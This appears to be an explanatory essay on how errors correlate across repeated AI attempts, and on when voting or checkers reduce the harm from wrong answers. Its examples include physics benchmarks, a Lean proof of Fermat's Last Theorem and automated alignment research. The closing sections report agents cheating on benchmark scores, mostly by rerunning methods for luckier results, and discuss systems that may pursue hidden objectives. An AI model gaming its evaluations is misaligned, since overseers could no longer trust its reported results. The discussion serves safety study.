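The Colombian and jury results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Manrique and colleagues compared a vote with the best of 15 unequal models. Liu mainly compared a jury with repeated answers from one model, and acknowledges that a jury's vote doesn't beat its strongest member when the members are very unequal. Wrong answers could also scatter more widely in one test than in the other, because a question with four options has only three wrong answers and a numerical question has many.

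### Two questions with the same votes

All of these studies used questions with an answer key. Without one, votes can't show how hard a question is. Suppose that 70% of attempts at one question give the right answer and the other 30% all give the same wrong answer, while on another question the proportions are reversed. θ is 0.3 for the first question and 0.7 for the second, but the votes split about 70 to 30 on both. Running more attempts would give a more precise estimate of the split, but it wouldn't show which answer is right.

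Past experience can help us judge whether the majority is right. If a 70% majority is right nine times as often as it is wrong, its answer has a 90% chance of being right. Ten thousand attempts at the new question would leave that figure at 90%, because the votes split the same way whether the majority is right or wrong. We can estimate the nine-to-one ratio only from questions whose answers somebody knows.

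Asking for confidence as well as votes does not solve the problem. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proved this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, using two questions about American state capitals. They imagined perfectly rational voters who know how people would vote if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no", but don't know which answer is correct. Each voter starts from what everyone knows and updates on one piece of private evidence.

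| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting "yes" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Share who would vote "yes" if "yes" were true | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share who would vote "yes" if "no" were true | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidences are identical for the two questions, so any rule that uses only those must give both questions the same answer and get one wrong. The questions differ in how people would have voted if the other answer had been true.

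Prelec and colleagues therefore ask voters to predict how others will vote, and choose the answer that is more popular than predicted. On the Philadelphia question, voters expect a "yes" share between 2/3 and 20/21. The actual share is 2/3, lower than they expected, so the method chooses "no". On the Columbia question, they expect a share between 1/6 and 2/3. The actual share is again 2/3, but this is higher than they expected, so the method chooses "yes". In tests with people on 490 questions, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

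The method depends on voters who know something about what others believe, such as the minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect most people to say Philadelphia. Experiments with people can't show whether AI agents have comparable knowledge of how other attempts will go wrong. Even with ideal voters, the method finds only the answer that best fits the available evidence, and on a research question that evidence may be misleading.

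A large majority can still be informative on average. McCoy (2018) ran simulations with randomly generated yes-or-no questions in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*. A 90% majority was right about 90% of the time, while a 55% majority was little better than chance. These figures depend on the mix of questions McCoy assumed, and they would be lower for a research agenda with more misleading questions.

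### Estimating difficulty from solved questions

The most direct way to estimate θ is to attempt a question with a known answer many times. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, did this with four models and three sets of automatically graded questions. They typically collected 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures (the temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words). Success rates changed with temperature, so an estimate of θ applies only to the settings that produced it.

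A question's hardness is defined here as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of at least one success. It equals −1/ln θ, where θ is the probability that an attempt fails, so it is 2.8 for θ = 0.7 and about 100 for θ = 0.99. Even with many attempts, estimates were poor for the hardest questions, which had only a few successes.

A group can estimate how much difficulty varies by making only two attempts at each of many solved questions. The share of attempts that fail estimates E[θ], and the share of pairs in which both fail estimates E[θ²]. The variance is E[θ²] − E[θ]². In the two-class example, 1,000 questions would produce about 88 wrong first attempts and 49 pairs with both wrong, for a variance of about 0.04. The share of those 49 pairs with matching answers estimates c for the questions on which both attempts tend to fail.

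Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, analysed Knight and Leveson's 27 programs using counts of how many failed on each input. They estimated the programs' average failure probability with a standard error of less than 1% of the estimate, but stressed that this precision applied only to those 27 programs and would not carry over to programs written by other people. Their method also assumes that programs very rarely give identical wrong outputs, so that comparing outputs reveals every failure. That assumption fails when an attractive error leads several programs to the same wrong output.

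Manrique and colleagues fitted an item response model to their results, as Jo and colleagues did with the leaderboards. With only 15 models, the estimates of each question's difficulty were imprecise, especially for questions that every model or no model got right. The method can place a solved question on a scale of difficulty, but it can't place a new one, because no answers to it have been marked right or wrong. To estimate a new question's difficulty, someone would first have to find features, such as subject or length, that predict it.

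How hard a question is for weaker models can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues measured how hard each item was for their small open judges, then adjusted the frontier judges' errors for it. If that difficulty explained the errors the frontier judges shared, the adjustment should have reduced the correlation between their errors. The correlation hardly changed on one dataset (0.465 before, 0.467 after) and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another.

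Showing that errors are rare takes far more evidence than estimating a high failure rate. Littlewood and colleagues give a figure of about 4,600 failure-free trials for 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. A process with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each trial would get through 4,600 trials without a failure only about 1% of the time (0.999^4600 ≈ 0.01). To claim that its agreed answers are this reliable, a group would need about 4,600 solved questions on which its attempts agreed and the agreed answer was always right. With 44 such questions, it could claim with the same confidence that at most 10% of its agreed answers are wrong.

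In either case, the solved questions must be representative of those for which the group will rely on agreement. The group can learn almost nothing about agreement on frontier questions from four thousand routine ones. Solved frontier questions are a better match, but they may have been easier than those still open, and their solutions may be in the models' training data.

### Questions that someone settles later

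A group can avoid the training-data problem by recording its attempts at open questions and scoring each attempt once a proof or an experiment settles the question. This measures agreement on real research, but only on questions that somebody settles.

Suppose half of all frontier questions have θ = 0.5 and half have θ = 0.9, c is 0.3 for all of them, and people eventually settle only the easier half. Agreed answers would be right 77% of the time on the settled questions and 4% of the time on the unsettled ones. A group that expected its 77% record to hold on the open questions would be badly overconfident, and waiting longer would not correct this estimate unless people began to settle the harder half.

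The process under test also changes. Littlewood and colleagues describe a cautious rule for software, which is to treat a program as new after every repair and count only the failure-free operation since then. A group that applied this rule to AI research would have to start a new record each time it adopted a new model, perhaps before anyone had settled the questions the old one was used on.

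## What do the models predict where the hardest questions matter most?

Scoring agents by the share of questions they get right counts every question equally. In research, though, a wrong answer may waste an afternoon if the question is routine, or years if a whole research programme depends on it. If the hard questions are also the important ones, a second attempt prevents a smaller share of the harm than you would expect from the overall failure rates, and a majority vote can increase the harm.

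### Weighting failures by importance

Let w(x) be the loss from failing on question x. If a loss occurs only when all N attempts fail, the expected loss per question is

E[w(x)θ(x)^N] = Σ Q(x) w(x) θ(x)^N

As before, this assumes that somebody can recognise a right answer. In the two-class example, suppose that a failure on a routine question costs 1 and a failure on a frontier question costs 20. The 20 is as invented as the difficulties. The expected loss with one attempt is

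0.9 × 1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.7 = 1.42

and with two attempts it is

0.9 × 1 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 20 × 0.7² = 0.98

The second attempt removes 31% of the loss. It would remove 44% if all questions counted equally, and 91% if every question had the average θ of 0.088, so that the attempts failed independently.

Weighting the questions has the same effect as changing the input profile. Multiplying each Q(x) by w(x) and rescaling the results to add up to one raises the share of frontier questions from 10% to 69%. Eckhardt and Lee's theorem still applies. Two attempts now fail together 1.4 times as often as independent attempts would, down from 6.4 times. The ratio falls because a profile full of hard questions has a high failure rate to begin with. The second attempt actually protects less than before, so you can't tell how much protection a group is getting from a measure of dependence alone.

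Here, a majority vote among three attempts raises the expected loss from 1.42 to 1.57. The table varies the invented numbers to show which of them matter.

| Cost of a frontier failure | θ on frontier questions | Loss removed by a second attempt, with a perfect checker | Change in loss from a vote among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 44% | −10% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 33% | +7% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 31% | +11% |
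| 100 | 0.7 | 30% | +12% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 61% | −14% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 11% | +7% |

Once frontier failures count more than about five times as much as routine ones, nearly all the loss comes from frontier questions, and a second attempt removes a share of it close to 1 − θ, where θ is the difficulty of those questions. The exact weight therefore hardly affects the benefit of a second attempt, but θ matters much more. A second attempt removes most of the loss at θ = 0.4, and voting helps as well, but neither helps much at θ = 0.9.

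The weight given to frontier failures matters most to the vote when that weight is small. With θ = 0.7, a vote among three reduces the loss if a frontier failure is less than about twice as bad as a routine one, and increases it otherwise. Voting can therefore be a mistake even for a group that considers its hard questions only a few times as important as its routine ones.

The formula also gives equal weight to two kinds of failure. A group whose perfect checker rejects every attempt knows it has no answer, while a group that votes for a wrong answer may build on it. Believing a wrong answer usually does more harm than having none, so the comparison above probably makes voting look better than it is.

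### How many attempts does a hard question need?

With a perfect checker, the failure probability is at most a target p once N is at least ln p / ln θ. The following values of N meet a target of one in 1,000.

| θ | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 135 |
| 0.99 | 688 |

Someone who knew only the average θ of 0.088 would order three attempts at every question, but all three would fail on 34% of frontier questions.

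On very hard questions, where θ is close to 1, the number of attempts needed is roughly 6.9/(1 − θ). Improving the agent so that the chance of success on a single attempt, 1 − θ, rises from 1% to 5% cuts that number from 688 to 135.

The formula for the loss also shows where the next attempt should go. If a question has already had N attempts, one more reduces its expected loss by

wθ^N − wθ^(N+1) = wθ^N(1 − θ)

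For questions of equal weight, attempt N + 1 is most valuable where θ = N/(N + 1), so a second attempt is most valuable where θ is 0.5 and a tenth where θ is 0.9. As the number of attempts grows, extra attempts should go to harder questions, but never to a question with θ = 1. If a group had to plan all its attempts in advance and each required the same resources, every frontier question in the weighted example should get 17 attempts before any routine question gets its second.

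Nobody knows θ for an open question, and each failure raises the best estimate of it. Suppose a group thinks it equally likely that θ = 0.7 and that the agent cannot answer the question (θ = 1). After ten failures, the chance that the agent can answer it is under 3%, and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is under 1%. By then, changing the process makes more sense than running it again.

The next table compares some ways of doing that in the weighted example. The different method fails on half the frontier questions that the first method gets wrong.

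| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.42 |
| Three attempts and a majority vote | 1.57 |
| Two attempts and a perfect checker | 0.98 |
| Three attempts and a perfect checker | 0.69 |
| One attempt by each of two methods, and a perfect checker | 0.70 |
| One attempt by a better agent, with θ = 0.49 on frontier questions | 1.00 |

Replacing the vote with a checker more than halves the loss from the same three attempts. Using a different method achieves with two attempts nearly what repetition achieves with three, but only if its difficulty function differs enough from the first method's. The better agent does about as well alone as two ordinary attempts with a checker. It also gives only one answer, so nobody has to recognise the right one, an advantage the figures don't include.

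### How uneven is AI's success at research?

Two improvements can raise overall accuracy equally but lower the expected loss by very different amounts. In the two-class example, accuracy rises from 91.2% to 92.1% if θ falls either from 0.02 to 0.01 on routine questions or from 0.7 to 0.61 on frontier questions. With the weights above, the routine improvement lowers the expected loss by 0.6% and the frontier improvement lowers it by 13%.

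Real success rates vary widely between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18, the agents succeeded an estimated 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

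If every task within a category were equally hard and a perfect checker were available, reaching a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take five attempts at a monitoring task and 25 at a serving-code task. Difficulty surely varies within categories, so the true numbers must be higher. These rates also differ slightly from θ because they count an agent that needed help as having failed. In those cases, the researcher who stepped in knew about the problem, which is safer than a wrong result that nobody notices.

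In the same estimates, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Failures therefore fell by 30% on the shorter tasks and 25% on the longer ones. Progress was fairly even, unlike in the earlier example, where only routine questions improved. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the trend doesn't reliably measure ability.

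Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate what agents can do in real research. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours well-defined tasks over messy ones. Naam finds that benchmarks imply leading models should complete tasks 33 times as long, at an 80% success rate, as OpenAI's internal data imply. The size of that gap is uncertain, because researchers may give agents tasks they half expect the agents to fail, but the selection effect is harder to dismiss. If the questions with answer keys are easier than the rest, every θ measured on them is too low for the others.

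One of the best recent results comes from questions with an answer key. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. With internet access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21.

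Astra failed only one problem, which asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and the other four agents failed it too. Running all five agents and letting a perfect checker choose among their answers would therefore have solved 49 problems, the same number as Astra alone. One problem is too few to estimate a correlation, but the shared failure is what the theory predicts when a strong agent fails only the hardest question.

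The weaker agents' mistakes are more informative about how failures coincide. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini and GLM both used formulas from a published paper that hold only in five dimensions. A group that compared only those two agents might well have missed the error. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the later ones, which is largely why it solved fewer problems with internet access (21) than without (26).

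Chandra and colleagues at first marked Astra wrong on several other problems. When the experts who had written those problems rechecked their solutions, they found subtle errors, and Astra's answers were right. Once an agent is more reliable than the people who check it, a disagreement is often evidence that the checker is wrong.

Astra's score of 49 out of 50 doesn't measure how well it would do on open problems, because Chandra and colleagues left out important ones. They describe their collection as "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result by known techniques. They also ran each agent only once with internet access, so we can't tell which problems Astra would always solve and which it solved by luck. Even on problems of this kind, with only 50 trials, Astra's true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

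Chandra and colleagues write that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something calculable. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable one when stuck. They say they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may see things differently. If they are right, θ is low for the calculation at the end of a physics project and much higher for the steps before it.

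*PHYRD* (2026), a collection of 106 derivation problems in theoretical physics, warns that numerical agreement alone does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. The remaining failures on its problems include missing arguments and mistakes about the structure of the theory, as well as algebra slips. A derivation that reached the right number by luck may fail when someone reuses it on another case.

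### When a computer can check the proof

Machine-checked proof is the strongest exception to this pessimism about hard questions. For a question stated in a formal language, a proof assistant such as Lean is about the closest thing there is to a perfect checker, so wrong attempts use computing time but do not mislead anyone.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete proof of the theorem to pass such a check. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

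We can use invented error rates to illustrate how much the checker contributes to a derivation of that size. If each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems independently had a one in 1,000 chance of containing an undetected error, the chance that all were sound would be less than one in a trillion. A second unchecked derivation would almost certainly contain errors too. With a checker, an agent can retry each theorem until it passes. Even at θ = 0.7, this takes an average of 3.3 attempts per theorem, or about 98,000 in all, which is a large but manageable number.

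*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the formal proof using an early version of a newer model and more general tools. This second success is useful evidence about the agents, but it adds almost nothing to the case for the theorem because the checker had already accepted a proof in September.

The agents had a detailed human argument to follow. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog of a mathematician who had been formalising a more modern proof, Anthropic's version follows a 1995 account of the original argument. Translating a known proof is presumably much easier than finding a new one. But according to Chandra and colleagues, AI agents have also solved important open problems in mathematics. These include the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute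 offered a million-dollar prize, and they cite a formal proof of that result. They know of no comparable breakthrough by agents in theoretical physics. We would expect this difference if repeated attempts work only on questions whose answers can be checked, but it could also arise because good problems are hard to choose in physics.

The remaining danger is that the formal statement does not express the intended question, a fault that the ordinary-language statement of Erdős problem 728 had. This danger can be greatest for hard questions. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an error in the formal statement makes the problem easy, and that attempts fail 10% of the time on the easy version but 95% of the time on the intended one (θ = 0.95).

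| Attempts, all using the same formal statement | Chance that an accepted proof proves the wrong statement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 100 | 2% |

The rate is high after one attempt because a misstated problem is easy to prove, while the intended one is hard. A quick success on a famously hard problem is a reason to reread the statement. More attempts lower the rate because correctly stated problems also get proved, but only checking the statements can bring it below the original 2%.

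Checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim is simple for Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2, and a reader can compare that sentence with one line of Lean. A statement that relies on hundreds of new definitions takes far more work to check, so a group might reasonably have several agents formalise it separately and then look for differences. Hard mathematical questions become much safer to delegate if their formal statements are checked this way. This doesn't yet apply to questions that nobody knows how to state formally, such as whether a new AI system is safe to release.

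### Why alignment research is hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise because anyone can check the answer, such as whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that humans systematically misjudge.

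Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next generation safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that this assessment could be badly overconfident even if the agents are honest. Indirect tests are hard to interpret, and the assessment must combine many uncertain results that may all be wrong for the same reason.

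Ten research papers might each provide evidence that the next system is safe. Their combined evidence would be strong if the papers were independent, but all ten might rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory might be false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers were independent, all ten would mislead with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose the papers share a theory that has a 5% chance of being false, and that all ten mislead if it is. If each paper's overall chance of being misleading is still 20% and their errors are otherwise independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about 5%. Ten more papers within the same theory would barely change this figure.

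This is a common influence of the kind Salako modelled, but it affects different studies that support one conclusion, not repeated derivations of one result. Bowkis and colleagues trace such dependence to the weights and training that agents share, the biases that human reviewers share, and the assumptions and methods shared across the research process. They add that results can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two determine the third. Studies that compare AI models only in pairs, as most of those described earlier do, could miss this kind of dependence.

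They expect errors in automated alignment research to be harder to find than errors in human research, partly because they think agents will make "alien" mistakes, unlike the ones human reviewers have learned to look for. This probably makes review less effective. But if agents and people tend to make different mistakes, a person who derives the result separately is less likely to repeat the agent's error, so the covariance between their difficulty functions should be lower. This strengthens the case for an occasional human derivation, at least where people can still do the work.

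Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward, which are to train agents on tasks that people can supervise and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, or to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. They think both have unsolved problems. It is hard to confirm that a skill has carried over when nobody can grade the real task, and existing methods for breaking up a judgement don't include a way to recombine parts whose uncertainties are correlated. Selecting a few key papers would simplify the correlations, but people would then have to trust whoever selects them.

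All this is a theoretical argument, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how correlated errors in alignment research are. Experiments on questions with known answers, such as Fermi problems and multiple-choice tests, give some reason to expect substantial correlation. How much of that correlation carries over to safety assessments is unknown.

### Alignment failures that benchmarks can measure

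In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents work on ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to propose training methods, try them on a small model and receive scores on three to five public benchmarks.

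On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety. On each of the seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

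Taking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, and in 26 of those an agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. When the checker is imperfect, repetition can raise the score without improving the answer, so the unseen benchmark is more convincing than the scores the agents were trying to raise.

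The agents' attempts were far from independent. They read a common survey of the literature, posted results to a shared forum and built on each other's code. For most faults they converged on one approach, and for sycophancy 98% of their methods used the same basic technique. Sharing seems to have helped, as good shared notes did in the earlier example. In a test on sycophancy, the best method closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score when agents could use the forum and 17% when they couldn't, though each figure comes from a single run.

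Having a judge reject ideas that were not novel enough had mixed effects. Benchmark scores were as good or better. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The lack of variety did little visible harm when there were benchmarks to identify what works. A flaw in the favoured technique that the benchmarks could not detect would be more worrying, because nearly every method would share it.

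The experiment contains a mild example. To protect the model's general abilities, the researchers rejected any method that caused a statistically clear drop on one of three standard tests. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so all ten passed the check. Ten drops out of ten are much stronger evidence of a real decline than any single drop, but checking each case separately misses that evidence. Chen and colleagues report this pattern and conclude that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

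Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues for the distinction between problems that have an objective score and problems that don't, but they do not present their results as an answer to them. Their agents worked on faults that people had already described and built tests for, so an objective score decided which methods succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with judgements that have no such score, where one overconfident answer could lead to the release of a dangerous system. In the weighted formula, those questions have a very large w and no dependable checker. Chen and colleagues point out that a fault can also lack a benchmark because it first appears in a more capable model, or because it seemed too minor in weaker ones to deserve a test. Their agents would then have nothing to optimise.
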